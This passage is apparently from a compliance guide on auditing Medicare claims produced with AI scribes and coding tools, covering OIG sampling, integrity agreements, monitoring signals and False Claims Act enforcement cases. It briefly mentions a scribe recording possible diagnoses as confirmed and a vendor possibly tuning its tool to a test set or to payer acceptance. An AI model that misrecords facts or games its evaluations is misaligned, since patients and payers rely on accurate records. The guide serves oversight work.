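Government auditors use random samples to estimate how much Medicare has overpaid. One example is HHS OIG's *Sarasota Memorial Hospital Received At Least $12.1 Million in Medicare Overpayments* (2026). The Florida hospital has 904 beds, and Medicare paid it about $609 million for some 477,000 claims in 2020 and 2021.

OIG used data analysis to pick out 5,654 of those claims, worth $79.5 million, of kinds that earlier audits had found error-prone. It divided them into four groups by type and size of payment and drew a random sample from each, 100 claims in all. An outside contractor's clinicians and coders then compared each sampled claim with the medical record and judged 26 of them wrong.

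OIG projects the total overpayment for a group by multiplying the average overpayment per sampled claim by the number of claims in the group. For rehabilitation stays, the sample had $171,148 in overpayments across 20 claims, or about $8,557 per claim, which projects to $13.1 million across 1,529 claims. The projections for each group below are based on the published sample results.

| Group | Claims | Sampled | Wrong | Overpaid in sample | Projected to the group |
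|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 1,529 | 20 | 8 | $171,148 | $13.1 million |
| Other inpatient, up to $14,684 | 3,105 | 33 | 7 | $59,895 | $5.6 million |
| Other inpatient, over $14,684 | 705 | 32 | 4 | $40,851 | $0.9 million |
| Outpatient | 315 | 15 | 7 | $470 | Under $0.01 million |
| All | 5,654 | 100 | 26 | $272,364 | $19.6 million |

The 90% confidence interval runs from $12.2 million to $27.1 million. OIG recommends that the hospital refund the lower limit, which should fall below the true total 95% of the time. A larger sample would normally narrow the interval and raise the lower limit, so using only 100 claims probably favoured the hospital.

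Each sampled rehabilitation claim stands for about 76 others, so each judgement has a large effect on the estimated total. In its draft report, HHS OIG found 30 wrong claims and at least $17.7 million in overpayments. After reading the hospital's comments, it withdrew four of the errors and corrected the amounts for two more, which lowered the minimum by $5.5 million.

The hospital still rejected most of the findings. It argued that projection doesn't suit judgements about medical need because each patient is different. It also pointed out that Medicare's contractors may project only after finding a sustained or high level of error, or after education has failed to fix the problem. OIG answered that this limit doesn't apply to its audits, and that courts require a statistically valid method, not necessarily the most precise one.

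The hospital's argument about judgement is valid as a criticism of the statistics, even if it doesn't invalidate the audit. The interval accounts for chance in which claims OIG drew, but not for mistakes the contractor may have made in judging them. Nine of the 11 errors in the two ordinary inpatient groups depended on whether a doctor could reasonably have expected the patient to need hospital care across two midnights. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about that, and the hospital's reviewers disagreed with the contractor.

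None of the findings concerned AI. Only two of the inpatient errors were unsupported diagnoses, and together they cost Medicare $24. The contractor checked claims only against the medical record, so it would probably have passed Hale's. A clinic that copies OIG's sampling should add a check against the transcript.

### RAT-STATS

A provider can draw and analyse such a sample with RAT-STATS, the main statistical tool OIG's auditors use. The software is a free download from HHS OIG's *RAT-STATS* page. OIG doesn't generally require providers to use it, but it does in some settlements with small practices.

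The auditor numbers every claim in the population, enters the range and sample size into software, and gets a list of random numbers that identifies the claims to review. The software starts from a "seed" number, and anyone who later enters the same seed will get the same list, so the auditor can prove that nobody swapped an awkward claim for an easier one. In the Sarasota audit, OIG gave the hospital the seed and the numbered list of claims so the hospital could reproduce the selection.

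After the review, the auditor enters the overpayment for each claim, and the software calculates their average and variation. For sample-size calculations, OIG tells auditors to enter zero for an underpaid claim, because the aim is to estimate what the government overpaid. A clinic that wants to know how accurate its coding is should record underpayments separately, because entering zero leaves those errors out.

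### Claims reviews under integrity agreements

A provider that settles a civil case with the government often signs a corporate integrity agreement. The provider accepts several years of obligations, and in return OIG agrees not to seek its exclusion from Medicare and other federal programmes. Most of these agreements require an independent review organisation, usually an accounting, law or consulting firm, to check a sample of paid claims.

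According to HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement FAQs*, last updated in September 2025, more recent agreements require a random sample of 100 paid claims and have no error threshold. The provider repays any overpayments in the sample and then must determine whether the overpayment rules require it to look further. Many agreements with individual practitioners and small groups instead require a sample of 30 paid claims every quarter.

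Some older agreements start with a review of 50 claims. If the net financial error rate reaches 5%, the reviewer must examine a larger sample and investigate the billing system. This rate is overpayments minus underpayments, as a share of the amount paid, though people sometimes treat the 5% as an acceptable share of wrong claims. Suppose Medicare paid $5,000 for 50 claims, overpaying six by $40 each and underpaying two by $40 each. The net error is $160, or 3.2%, which is under the threshold even though eight of the 50 claims, or 16%, were wrong.

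Two other rules are worth borrowing. If the provider can't find the record behind a sampled claim, the reviewer must count the whole payment as an error and may not substitute another claim. For each overpayment, the reviewer must also determine whether someone chose the wrong code, entered the right one incorrectly, or relied on software that converted it into another. For an AI-assisted claim, the reviewer would check the transcript, the draft, the signature and the code in turn. In Hale's claim, the reviewer would trace the error to the scribe and the doctor's review, not to the coder.

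A small practice can manage a sample of 30 claims a quarter, but finding no errors in one sample rules out only error rates above about 10%. After four quarters with no errors found, the practice can rule out rates above about 2.5%, provided the tool and the staff haven't changed.

According to Arnold & Porter's *Inside OIG's New CIA Template* (2026), OIG's March 2026 agreement with Kinex Medical Company was the first of these agreements to address AI expressly. A provider under the new template must disclose whether it used generative AI in its compliance programme or in reports to OIG, explain how, and verify the accuracy of the content. A provider that used a language model to audit its own claims would apparently have to check the model's work.

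The template also bars the compliance officer from running billing, coding or claims submission. It binds only those who sign it, but the reason for separating these jobs applies to any provider. A billing manager whose bonus depends on fast claims shouldn't also measure how many of those claims are wrong.

### Why a 98% clean-claim rate doesn't show accuracy

The clean-claim rates that vendors advertise depend on what payers can check. A payer's software can check that the patient is a member and that the codes exist and are compatible with each other. It has no access to the visit itself, and normally none to the note.

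If payers accept 98% of the 50,000 claims a year from the clinic in the earlier example, they reject 1,000. If 3,300 claims are wrong, payers still accept 2,300 wrong claims even when every claim they reject is a wrong one. The true figure would be higher because many rejections have nothing to do with the diagnosis or the level of the visit, such as those for a mistyped membership number.

Payment is no better as evidence that reviews work. HHS OIG's *Podiatrists’ Claims for Evaluation and Management Services Did Not Comply With Medicare* (2025) examined a random sample of 100 claims from 1.37 million that Medicare had already paid to podiatrists, and found that 44 didn't meet Medicare's requirements. All the claims combined an office visit with another service on the same day, a type that Medicare's contractors already had concerns about, so 44% isn't typical of billing in general.

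Relying on the clean-claim rate could even encourage the wrong behaviour. If a vendor adjusts a coding tool to avoid rejections, the tool will get better at choosing code combinations that payers accept, whether or not they describe the visit. McGuireWoods calls the rate an operational metric and warns against treating it as protection. A billing manager can still use it to estimate rework.

### Signals between audits

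Audits take time, so a clinic also needs figures that its systems can produce every week. A change in one of these figures can show where to audit next, although none of them measures accuracy.

| Signal | Reason for concern | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate for AI suggestions rises | Coders have stopped checking | The tool has improved |
| Reviewers add many codes and remove few | They look only for missing diagnoses | Doctors really do leave out more than they invent |
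| Median review time falls | Reviewers are skimming | Drafts are shorter, or reviewers are used to the screen |
| Higher-paying codes become more common after launch | The tool or its prompts favour them | Notes are more complete, or patients are sicker |
| Staff loosen the tool's settings | Someone wants claims to move faster | The old settings produced too many false alarms |

The acceptance rate becomes much more informative once an audit has shown how often the tool is wrong. Coders can't have caught more errors than the number of codes they rejected or changed, so:

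highest possible catch rate = share of codes rejected or changed ÷ share of proposed codes that are wrong

If 10% of the tool's codes are wrong and a coder rejects only 1% of them all, the coder catches at most one error in ten (1% ÷ 10%). A provider doesn't need a seeded test to see that this review isn't working. But a 10% rejection rate wouldn't show that the review works, because the coder may be rejecting correct codes and accepting wrong ones.

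A provider also needs an audit to interpret the number of codes that reviewers add and remove. Suppose reviewers added 900 diagnoses last quarter and removed 12. If a random audit finds unsupported diagnoses about as often as missing ones, the reviewers are looking for missing diagnoses but not for unsupported ones. If it finds almost no unsupported diagnoses, 12 removals may be about right.

Changes to the software's settings are easy to overlook because they don't appear on individual claims. McGuireWoods notes that users can adjust confidence thresholds, suppress warnings or bypass the exception queue to get more claims through. The clinic should log each change, who made it and why.

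Managers should use these signals to choose what to audit, not to grade individual coders, because coders graded on them could reject a few harmless suggestions a day to look conscientious.

### The comparison with coding before launch

A provider can't learn much from a shift toward higher-paying codes unless it knows how its coding would have changed without the AI. McGuireWoods recommends an audit after launch that compares the AI's coding patterns with the provider's earlier ones. The comparison is stronger if the provider introduces the tool in stages.

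Suppose the share of level 4 visits rises from 45% to 52% among clinicians who have the scribe, and from 45% to 47% among those still waiting for it. Two of the seven points probably come from something that affected everyone, such as a bad flu season, and the other five coincide with the scribe. A health system can't make this comparison if it gives every clinician the scribe on the same day. Comparing clinicians who chose to use it with those who didn't is a poor substitute, because the two groups may have already billed differently.

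Those five points could still reflect honest billing. To check, auditors would review level 4 claims from before and after launch, without knowing which period each came from, and decide whether that level was supported. With 200 claims from each period, they might find 12 unsupported claims before launch (6%) and 22 after (11%). That difference is just small enough to be due to chance, so the clinic would need a larger sample before deciding whether the tool was responsible.

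The older claims have no transcripts, so auditors can compare the two periods only by checking claims against the notes. That would show whether a coding tool picks levels too high, but not whether a scribe invents diagnoses. A clinic that wants a baseline for the accuracy of its notes has to collect it before launch, for example by recording a few weeks of visits while doctors still write their own notes, with patients' consent.

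### Retesting after each vendor update

A new version of the software can make new mistakes, and McGuireWoods advises providers to evaluate vendor updates before using them on claims. The simplest way is to run each new version on a fixed set of past visits for which clinicians and coders have agreed on the right note and codes.

Suppose the old version got 180 of 200 test visits right and the new one gets 184. The new version may have fixed 14 old errors and introduced ten new ones. If those ten all turn "possible" diagnoses into definite ones, the update could add the same false diagnosis to hundreds of claims before the next audit. The clinic should therefore compare the totals and also read the visits where the two versions disagree, which would take an afternoon for 24 visits.

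Reviewers need retesting too, because they have learned to look for the old version's mistakes. The next seeded test should include errors that the new version makes. If the vendor updates its model without announcing it, the clinic can notice by running the same 200 visits through the product every month. It should not share those visits with the vendor, which could tune the product to the test.

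## How have enforcement cases treated automated coding and weak review?

The US government has accused a hospital group of using a faulty automated rule to bill, and a wound-care company of letting software write false procedure notes. It has accused several other organisations of getting doctors to approve diagnoses that the patients didn't have or that made no difference to their care. None of the allegations is about generative AI or ambient scribes, so the cases apply only by analogy to providers that use these tools. The alleged conduct in every case began by early 2021, before such tools were common.

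All of these cases ended in settlements, in which the defendant agrees to pay, the government releases certain claims, and normally no court decides what happened or whether the defendant is liable. The public therefore knows most of these cases only from the government's side. The main exception is The Villages Health System, a Florida medical group that does not dispute a detailed list of facts.

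### A billing rule that counted vital signs

American hospitals bill for emergency visits at one of five levels, depending on how many hospital resources the visit used. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *UCHealth Agrees to Pay $23M to Resolve Allegations of Fraudulent Billing*, University of Colorado Health (UCHealth) hospitals automatically billed the top level whenever staff had checked a patient's vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, more times than the number of hours the patient spent in the department. The rule excluded stays of less than an hour, but otherwise applied regardless of how ill the patient was or what else the hospital did. It was allegedly in use from November 2017 to March 2021.

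Suppose a man with a sprained ankle spends two and a half hours in the department, and a nurse takes his blood pressure three times. Because the readings outnumber the hours, the rule would bill his visit at the level meant for the most demanding cases. A coder who checked the claim would confirm both numbers and could conclude that the software had worked correctly, and would find the error only by questioning the rule.

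The government alleged that UCHealth knew the rule did not meet the requirements of Medicare and TRICARE, the military health programme, because it didn't reasonably reflect the resources used. The Justice Department's announcement mentions neither human review of these claims nor a warning, but Arnold & Porter's *Beware of Automated or AI-Generated Billing Coding to Government Healthcare Programs* (2024) reports that CMS had identified UCHealth as a "high outlier" in its use of billing codes. It's unclear when CMS did so or who at UCHealth knew. A hospital may be an outlier for an innocent reason, such as having sicker patients, but it can check that by reading a few dozen charts.

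UCHealth settled for $23 million in November 2024. It denied the allegations and said it wanted to avoid potentially long and costly litigation, according to CBS News' *UCHealth settles federal fraud case for $23M*. HHS-OIG's *UCHealth Agrees To Pay $23M To Resolve Allegations Of Fraudulent Billing* reports that UCHealth refused to accept compliance-related terms in the settlement.

### Software that wrote the procedure notes

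Vohra Wound Physicians sends doctors to nursing homes to treat wounds at the bedside. Much of this work is debridement, the removal of dead or unhealthy tissue. Medicare pays more for surgical debridement, which cuts deeper, than for selective debridement, which removes only dead tissue.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that for eight years Vohra's record software gave doctors only one option, "debridement", and billed every debridement as surgical. The company had briefly offered a selective debridement option in a pilot that began in late 2014. Medicare refused many of the selective claims because its fixed payment to the nursing home already covered the procedure. In February 2015 a senior manager reported the refusals by email. The company's founder, Dr Ameet Vohra, allegedly ordered an urgent update, and the selective option was gone about two days later.

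The software also added details that the doctor had not entered. A doctor could record how much dead tissue a wound contained, but had no field for how much they had removed. The software treated all of it as removed, wrote that amount into the note and calculated the bill from it. Medicare has one code for the first 20 square centimetres and an add-on code for each further 20 or part of 20. A wound with 90 square centimetres of dead tissue would produce one basic code and four add-ons, even if the doctor had removed only a third of it. The government counted more than 170,000 claims for add-on codes. The software also inserted phrases such as "with clean surgical technique", which read like the doctor's own account.

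Vohra's doctors were in the best position to spot these errors because they had just performed the procedure. But the software generated and submitted the claim automatically when the doctor finished the note. In a recruitment video, one of the company's supervising doctors told applicants that "you don't have to do any of the billing or coding yourself". Doctors also had little power to overrule the software, which required a debridement if they recorded any dead tissue, unless they picked one of a few exceptions. The company allegedly retrained doctors who used the exceptions too often.

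In April 2023, after the government had begun asking questions, Vohra restored the selective option. Doctors who wanted it had to choose a reason for not performing the surgical kind, but they could choose the surgical kind without giving a reason. Like a leading prompt, the screen made it easier to choose the more expensive option.

According to the government, the company had several warnings about its billing software. Whenever a doctor debrided one wound and made a note about another, the software added a separate charge for examining the second wound. Medicare allows that charge only if the examination is significant and separate from the procedure. In 2016 Dr Vohra wrote that doctors "cannot stop" the software from generating these charges. In 2018 a Medicare contractor sent the company guidance on when they are allowed. In 2019 an outside expert hired by Vohra reviewed 2,201 of them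 and found an error rate of 30.85%. Senior managers allegedly received a summary of the results but returned no money and took no immediate steps to correct the software.

Vohra also looked into complaints about individual visits. In February 2019 a nursing home administrator reported a note in which a doctor recorded applying an anaesthetic gel and debriding a wound with a curette, a small scraping tool. The patient and the wound nurse said she had done neither. The doctor replied that she had debrided the wound but might have used the edge of a ruler. She said the software forced her to choose an anaesthetic, and that she couldn't remember whether she had applied one. Vohra concluded there was no compliance issue.

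A reviewer could have caught some of the alleged errors from the records alone by comparing a few consecutive notes. Every week for seven weeks, one patient's notes recorded the removal of 0.02 square centimetres of tissue from the same toe wound and stated that the doctor had removed all the dead tissue. Dead tissue can form again within a week, but it is unlikely to form in exactly the same amount seven times, so a reviewer would have had reason to ask the doctor about it.

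Other errors could be found only with evidence from outside the record. In January 2024, Vohra billed for cutting into muscle in an 89-year-old man's wound, but photographs that other staff took the day before and the day after showed intact skin. Vohra did not photograph wounds, allegedly on Dr Vohra's orders, so its own reviewers would have had no similar evidence to check. A transcript could have provided such evidence for Mr Hale's claim.

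Dr Vohra and his companies settled for $45 million in November 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M*, they also accepted a five-year integrity agreement under which an outside organisation will review both the claims and the software systems. Reviewers checking an ordinary sample of claims might have found that the notes supported the codes, because the software wrote the notes to match them.

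Rose (2025), a healthcare lawyer, applies the case to AI, arguing that pre-programmed record systems and manipulated algorithms can lead to False Claims Act liability. The harm is similar, since an AI scribe that documents a physical examination for a telephone call also records an observation that no clinician made. The comparison is weaker on fault, because Vohra's managers allegedly chose the false sentences, and nobody at a clinic chooses an AI scribe's errors. A clinic would be closer to Vohra's position if it knew its scribe kept adding examinations that never happened and went on using it unchanged.

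The government accused Vohra of making false records as well as false claims. It based the false-records accusation on text that looked like a doctor's observations but came from the software. Because the case settled, no court ruled on that accusation, but a "reviewed and verified" statement that is added automatically could prompt a similar one.

### Coders who could add codes but not delete them

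The remaining cases concern risk adjustment in Medicare Advantage, where a diagnosis can raise a year's payment for a patient. The organisations had people review charts, and in most cases a doctor approved the extra diagnosis.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2020) summarises the allegations against Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group, and its affiliate, the Palo Alto Medical Foundation. The government and a relator alleged that Sutter and the foundation put diagnosis codes into patients' records before the doctors had seen the patients. After the visits, they alleged, coders who were not doctors added codes that the doctors had supposedly "missed" and replaced others with codes for more severe conditions. Sutter and the foundation also allegedly prohibited the coders from deleting unsupported codes.

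If the allegation is true, some of these reviewers had the record, the training and the time to recognise a false diagnosis, but no authority to remove it. Entering codes before the visit creates a different problem, because a doctor who opens a record that already lists heart failure has to decide to remove it, and automation bias makes the doctor more likely to leave it in than take it out.

The relator, Kathy Ormsby, managed the foundation's risk-adjustment project from 2013 to 2015. She audited its codes, found that large percentages of the codes that affected payment were false, and told management. The government alleged that management did nothing to fix the problem.

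Sutter's main defence was that Medicare had overpaid only if Sutter's error rate was higher than the rate in traditional Medicare. It argued that doctors in traditional Medicare also record unsupported diagnoses, and that the law requires CMS to make payments in traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage actuarially equivalent. The court rejected the argument in March 2020. Traditional Medicare generally pays by the service, so an unsupported diagnosis usually adds no cost there, but it can raise the payment in Medicare Advantage.

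A provider might similarly argue that its AI coding tool makes no more mistakes than its human coders did. The Sutter ruling does not settle whether that argument would work, because it dealt with the payment formula for Medicare Advantage. But it suggests that a court may not be persuaded by a comparison with other people's errors when the provider has kept money for codes it had reason to think were false.

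The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not find the allegations true. In August 2021, Sutter and several affiliates agreed to pay $90 million, according to Winston & Strawn's *Sutter Health's $90 Million FCA Settlement Highlights Enforcement Focus on Medicare Advantage* (2021). PubKGroup reports that Sutter had agreed in 2019 to refund $30 million for its other affiliates, in a deal that did not release it from liability under the False Claims Act.

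### Diagnoses added months after the visit

In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which runs both health plans and medical groups, agreed to pay $556 million over diagnoses that doctors had added to records between 2009 and 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* that Kaiser developed ways to mine patients' medical histories for conditions it had not yet reported to Medicare. Kaiser then allegedly sent doctors queries urging them to add those conditions to the notes of past visits through addenda. Many of these queries arrived months after the visit, and some more than a year after.

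A doctor had to agree to a diagnosis before it entered the record. But Kaiser allegedly set targets for individual doctors and facilities, singled out those that fell short, and tied bonuses to the results, so a doctor who refused every unsupported query would have looked like a poor performer.

Kaiser's doctors could also have made a claim false by adding a diagnosis the patient really had, because Medicare accepts a diagnosis for an outpatient visit only if it required or affected the patient's care at that visit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss Intervenors Complaint* (2023) summarises the government's case as covering both diagnoses that did not exist and diagnoses that had nothing to do with the visit. Suppose a doctor receives a query in June about a patient's visit the previous May for a sore throat. The doctor may truthfully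 confirm that the patient has diabetes, but the diagnosis doesn't belong on the claim if nobody dealt with it at that visit. A reviewer who checks only whether the patient has the condition would still approve the code.

According to the government, some of Kaiser's doctors warned that these were false claims, and its compliance office's audits found improper addenda. Kaiser allegedly ignored both. Two former employees, one of them a doctor, had sued as relators, and the relators' share of the settlement was $95 million. Bloomberg Law's *Kaiser Settles Medicare Fraud Allegations for $556 Million* (2026) reports that Kaiser did not admit liability.

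Independent Health, an insurer in Buffalo, New York, set up a subsidiary called DxID for similar work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medicare Advantage Provider Independent Health to Pay Up To $98M*, DxID searched old medical records and asked doctors for information that would support additional diagnoses. The government alleged that from 2011 until at least 2017 Independent Health knowingly submitted diagnoses that the records did not support. The announcement does not specify how much of the search DxID automated, or whether anyone inside the companies objected.

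Arnold & Porter (2025) reports that DxID allegedly charged nothing up front and kept 20% of "actual proven recoveries". Under those terms, DxID would have earned $600 for adding a diagnosis that brought in $3,000, but nothing for having a false diagnosis of the same value removed. A provider that pays a coding vendor a share of the extra revenue gives the vendor the same incentive, whether people or software read the charts.

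Under the December 2024 settlement, Independent Health will pay at least $34.5 million, and up to $63.5 million more depending on what it can afford. DxID's founder, Betsy Gaffney, agreed to pay another $2 million. Neither Gaffney nor Independent Health admitted wrongdoing, according to KFF Health News' *In Settling Fraud Case, New York Medicare Advantage Insurer, CEO Will Pay*. Independent Health must also hire an outside organisation to review a sample of patients' records and the company's risk adjustment controls every year.

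### Doctors who approved the additions

WilmerHale's *Recent DOJ Settlements Highlight False Claims Act Scrutiny of Medicare Advantage Providers* (2026) discusses three more settlements over diagnosis codes, which the government announced in August 2026. Only two have much to do with review. In the third, Monogram Health agreed to pay $2.4 million over unsupported diagnoses, but the government did not describe any role for software or any failed review.

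Complete Health, which operates medical groups in three states, agreed to pay $14.1 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medicare Advantage Provider Complete Health to Pay $14,100,000*, the company gave its coders and doctors incorrect guidance on codes for addiction and for depression and related disorders. Its coders then searched patients' records for these and other chronic conditions and prompted doctors to add diagnoses, even ones with no clinical basis, and the doctors added them.

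On paper, a coder and a doctor had approved each of those codes, but the company had given both the same wrong guidance, so the doctor was less likely to catch the coder's mistake.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with The Villages Health System, which treats people in a large Florida retirement community, lists facts the company does not dispute. From April 2020 to August 2024, its employees added diagnosis codes to the records of past visits, in some cases more than a year after the visit. Sometimes they also added text purporting to show that someone had monitored, evaluated or treated the condition. The employees sent each change to the clinician who had seen the patient, and the change entered the record only if that clinician accepted it. If the clinician had left, the chief medical officer or another medical director decided instead.

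The clinicians therefore had the formal authority to reject suggested diagnoses. In a second programme, called "Sprints", Villages made rejection less likely by suggesting a diagnosis only to clinicians who had already indicated that they were willing to record that kind of condition. Because this excluded sceptical clinicians, a high acceptance rate in the programme would have been almost no evidence that the diagnoses were right.

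The agreement mentions no early warning that Villages was adding false codes. In 2016 and 2019, outside consultants instead told the company that it was "undercoding", or failing to report valid diagnoses, and Villages took this into account in some decisions about staff pay. A major insurer had paid part of one consultant's fee. The advice may have been correct at the time, but a company that had heard only about missing codes had little reason to look for false ones.

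In August 2024 Villages hired lawyers to investigate, and it stopped both programmes once they identified the problem. A consultant then used RAT-STATS, OIG's sampling software, to draw a random sample of 100 patients for each of four years. The consultant checked whether the company's records supported each condition category, a group of related diagnoses that can raise the payment.

| Year of visits | Condition categories checked | Unsupported | Share |
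|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 318 | 91 | 28.6% |
| 2021 | 378 | 134 | 35.4% |
| 2022 | 395 | 164 | 41.5% |
| 2024 | 381 | 193 | 50.7% |

These samples covered all the codes Villages had submitted, not only those its employees had added later, so the figures don't show how often clinicians approved a false addition. The figures also depend on the consultant's standard, which gave no credit for changes made more than 90 days after a visit or approved by someone who had not treated the patient. Some of those patients may still have had the condition.

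Other errors were harder to defend. Some records listed morbid obesity for patients whose weight was too low for the diagnosis. Others listed a disorder of the platelets, the blood cells that help clotting, because the patient took aspirin or a blood thinner. An AI scribe makes the same mistake if it infers diabetes from a prescription for metformin.

The agreement does not describe any role for software in making these additions, but the government's objection to them is relevant to AI prompts because an AI tool could suggest additions far faster than employees can. As quoted in *Chart amendments and plan repayment sit at the center*, an article from the health-plan trade body RISE, the Justice Department considered an addition invalid if the treating clinician had not initiated it and it was either late or lacked that clinician's approval. A late addition could therefore be invalid even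 if the treating clinician had approved it. A prompt that a doctor answers on the day of the visit would not fail this test, although the diagnosis would still need support. The Justice Department did not define "late" by a number of days, and a settlement binds only the parties to it.

Villages agreed to a liability of $541.5 million. Because it has filed for bankruptcy, the government holds a claim for that sum against its remaining assets. Any money the insurers return to Medicare reduces the claim. The consultant estimated that Medicare had overpaid the insurers by $416 million, of which $361 million reached Villages. The settlement is one and a half times the amount that reached Villages, well below the triple damages that the False Claims Act normally allows. The government gave Villages credit for reporting itself, cooperating and correcting the problem.

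### Who set the rule, who knew, and which way review ran

| Case | Who set the rule or the programme | Who allegedly knew of a problem | Which way the review or rule worked | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCHealth | The hospital group | UCHealth; CMS had flagged its coding | The rule assigned only the top level | $23 million |
| Vohra | Dr Vohra and senior managers | The same people, from an outside audit | Doctors could not choose the cheaper procedure until 2023 | $45 million |
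| Sutter Health | Sutter and its affiliate | Managers, from internal audits | Coders could add codes but not delete them | $90 million |
| Kaiser Permanente | Kaiser | Kaiser, from its doctors and compliance office | Queries asked for additions | $556 million |
| Independent Health | The insurer and DxID | The companies; no specific warning described | DxID's fee rewarded additions | Up to $98 million |
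| Complete Health | The company, through its guidance | No specific warning described | Prompts asked for additions | $14.1 million |
| Villages Health | The company | Managers, after an outside review in 2024 | Staff proposed additions until 2024, then searched for false codes | $541.5 million |

In each case the government blamed a rule, a programme or an instruction that the organisation had chosen, not a careless coder. Vohra's managers, for example, allegedly produced eight years of false claims partly by removing one option from a menu. A clinic that buys an AI tool doesn't write the model's rules, but it usually makes other choices that matter, such as which prompts doctors see, how easily doctors can decline them, and whether claims go out without a check.

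Some of the most damaging warnings at Vohra, Sutter and Kaiser came from audits that the organisations had run or paid for. A provider that measures its reviews properly will probably get a bad result at some point too. In these cases, the government complained that managers had the results and did not act on them. The people who do the checking may also sue. Ormsby did so after auditing the Palo Alto foundation's codes, and the relator against Complete Health had been an associate director of risk adjustment at an insurer that worked with the company.

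The government has more reason to pursue large sums and organisations that seem to have acted knowingly, so these cases are not a representative sample of weak reviews. Readers can infer little from them about how the government would treat a small clinic whose doctors signed a scribe's notes without reading them.

A provider can check for the one-way pattern by comparing its own counts of added and removed codes. When Villages finally had its coders search for unsupported codes, they started with visits from 2023 and focused on seven kinds of condition they considered high-risk. They rejected about 54% of the entries they reviewed.

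## Can a record of review defend a provider under the False Claims Act?

A record of review can help a provider show that it honestly believed a claim was true when it sent the bill. Honest belief is a defence under the False Claims Act, even if the claim turns out to be false. The provider still has to return the money it received for a false claim. If the record shows that managers knew about the errors and kept billing, it will help the government.

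### The four elements of a case

In *United States ex rel. Sheldon v. Allergan Sales, LLC*, the federal appeals judge Berner (2026) lists four elements that a plaintiff must establish. The defendant must have made a false statement or engaged in a fraudulent course of conduct, and must have done so knowingly. The falsehood must have been material, and it must have caused the government to pay money or lose money it was owed.

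| Element | In Mr Hale's case | What a review record can change |
|---|---|---|
| Falsity | The clinic billed for managing heart failure that nobody had diagnosed | Nothing, if the claim is false |
| Knowledge | It depends on what Dr Osei and the clinic's managers knew about the scribe's errors | A great deal, for or against the clinic |
| Materiality | The diagnosis raised the visit from level 3 to level 4, and the fee with it | Very little |
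| Causing payment | The clinic sent the claim and Medicare paid it | Very little |

A record can still matter when the parties disagree about whether the claim was false. For example, Ms Abbott's hospital could use one to show that her doctor diagnosed anaemia, prescribed iron and ordered another blood test. That would be evidence that the code was right from the start.

The Act has no safe harbour that protects a provider from liability once a person has checked the claim. California's exemption for reviewed messages only removes the need for a disclaimer.

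### What the Supreme Court decided in *SuperValu*

The leading case on knowledge involved two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway, that often had to report their "usual and customary" drug prices when they billed Medicare and Medicaid. Relators alleged that both chains sold many drugs at a discount to most cash customers but reported their higher retail prices. Safeway allegedly charged $10 for a 90-day supply of one cholesterol drug in 94% of its cash sales, but reported prices as high as $108.

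The lower courts ruled for the chains because a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" to mean the retail price, and they considered it irrelevant whether the chains had read it that way. In June 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Its opinion, which the government attached to the United States' *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2023) in a case against Cigna, holds that the test is what the defendant itself knew and believed when it submitted the claim. A defendant can't escape liability with an interpretation its lawyers thought of later.

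The Court illustrated this with a driver who passes a sign reading "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". The sign alone is vague. But if a police officer has told the driver that anything over 50 mph is unreasonable, the driver can hardly argue later that someone else might have thought the sign allowed 80.

The Court also explained the Act's three kinds of knowledge. Actual knowledge means being aware of the information. Deliberate ignorance means being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to find out. Reckless disregard means being conscious of a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" that a claim is false and submitting it anyway.

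Osei knew that Hale had no diagnosis of heart failure but didn't notice that the note contained one. If that was an isolated slip, it was an honest mistake. But if Osei knew that the scribe often recorded possible diagnoses as confirmed ones and kept signing notes without reading them, the government could argue that Osei was conscious of a substantial risk.

The coder knew what was on the claim but not what had happened at the visit. A plaintiff might try to combine what the doctor and the coder each knew and attribute all of it to the clinic. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected that approach in a False Claims Act case in 2010, although courts elsewhere don't have to follow its ruling.

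The government quickly applied *SuperValu* to medical coding. Cigna had argued that the official guidelines for diagnosis codes were ambiguous. The United States replied that they were not, and that even if they were, ambiguity alone no longer prevents a finding of knowledge. So if a coding rule is unclear, a note the coder wrote on the day of the claim, explaining how they understood the rule, is better evidence than an expert's opinion years later that the code was arguable.

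In some areas of civil law, a person can be reckless by failing to notice a risk so obvious that anyone should have seen it. The Court didn't decide whether this also counts as recklessness under the Act. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Holds That False Claims Act Requires Subjective Inquiry* (2023) stresses the word "conscious" in the definition of reckless disregard and suggests that the ruling may be better for defendants than early reports implied. On that reading, a clinic that had never considered that its scribe might be wrong would be careless but not reckless.

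### Evidence of honest belief

Because the test concerns what the provider believed when submitting the claim, an entry made before the bill went out is better evidence than an explanation written after a subpoena arrives. Suppose the clinic's coder, Pruitt, accepts a level 4 visit for another patient and writes, "Two stable chronic illnesses in the note: hypertension, asthma." The scribe had mistakenly attributed the wife's asthma to the patient. The claim is false, but the entry shows that Pruitt believed the code was correct and why.

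Entries in which Pruitt rejected codes would help too. Snell & Wilmer's *When the Algorithm Cuts Both Ways* (2026) advises organisations to keep records of when clinicians reviewed, changed or rejected AI recommendations. The firm says that using AI doesn't change the knowledge standard, and that documented auditing and clinician oversight may help show good faith.

A jury would weigh these entries against the other evidence. According to Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, the relators in *SuperValu* planned to use internal emails to prove knowledge at trial. In one, a vice president wanted to make sure that the company's lawyer could defend the pricing policy. An email from a billing manager telling doctors to "just click through" could similarly discredit thousands of review records.

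A record of review is also a weaker defense if the reviewer relied on inaccurate or incomplete facts. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a mobile scanning company that relied on a lawyer's letter approving the fees it paid to doctors. The government alleged that the letter was based on fundamental inaccuracies, and the company settled for $8.3 million plus a share of future revenue. A reviewer's approval of billing codes has a similar weakness if the reviewer saw only the passages that the coding tool selected.

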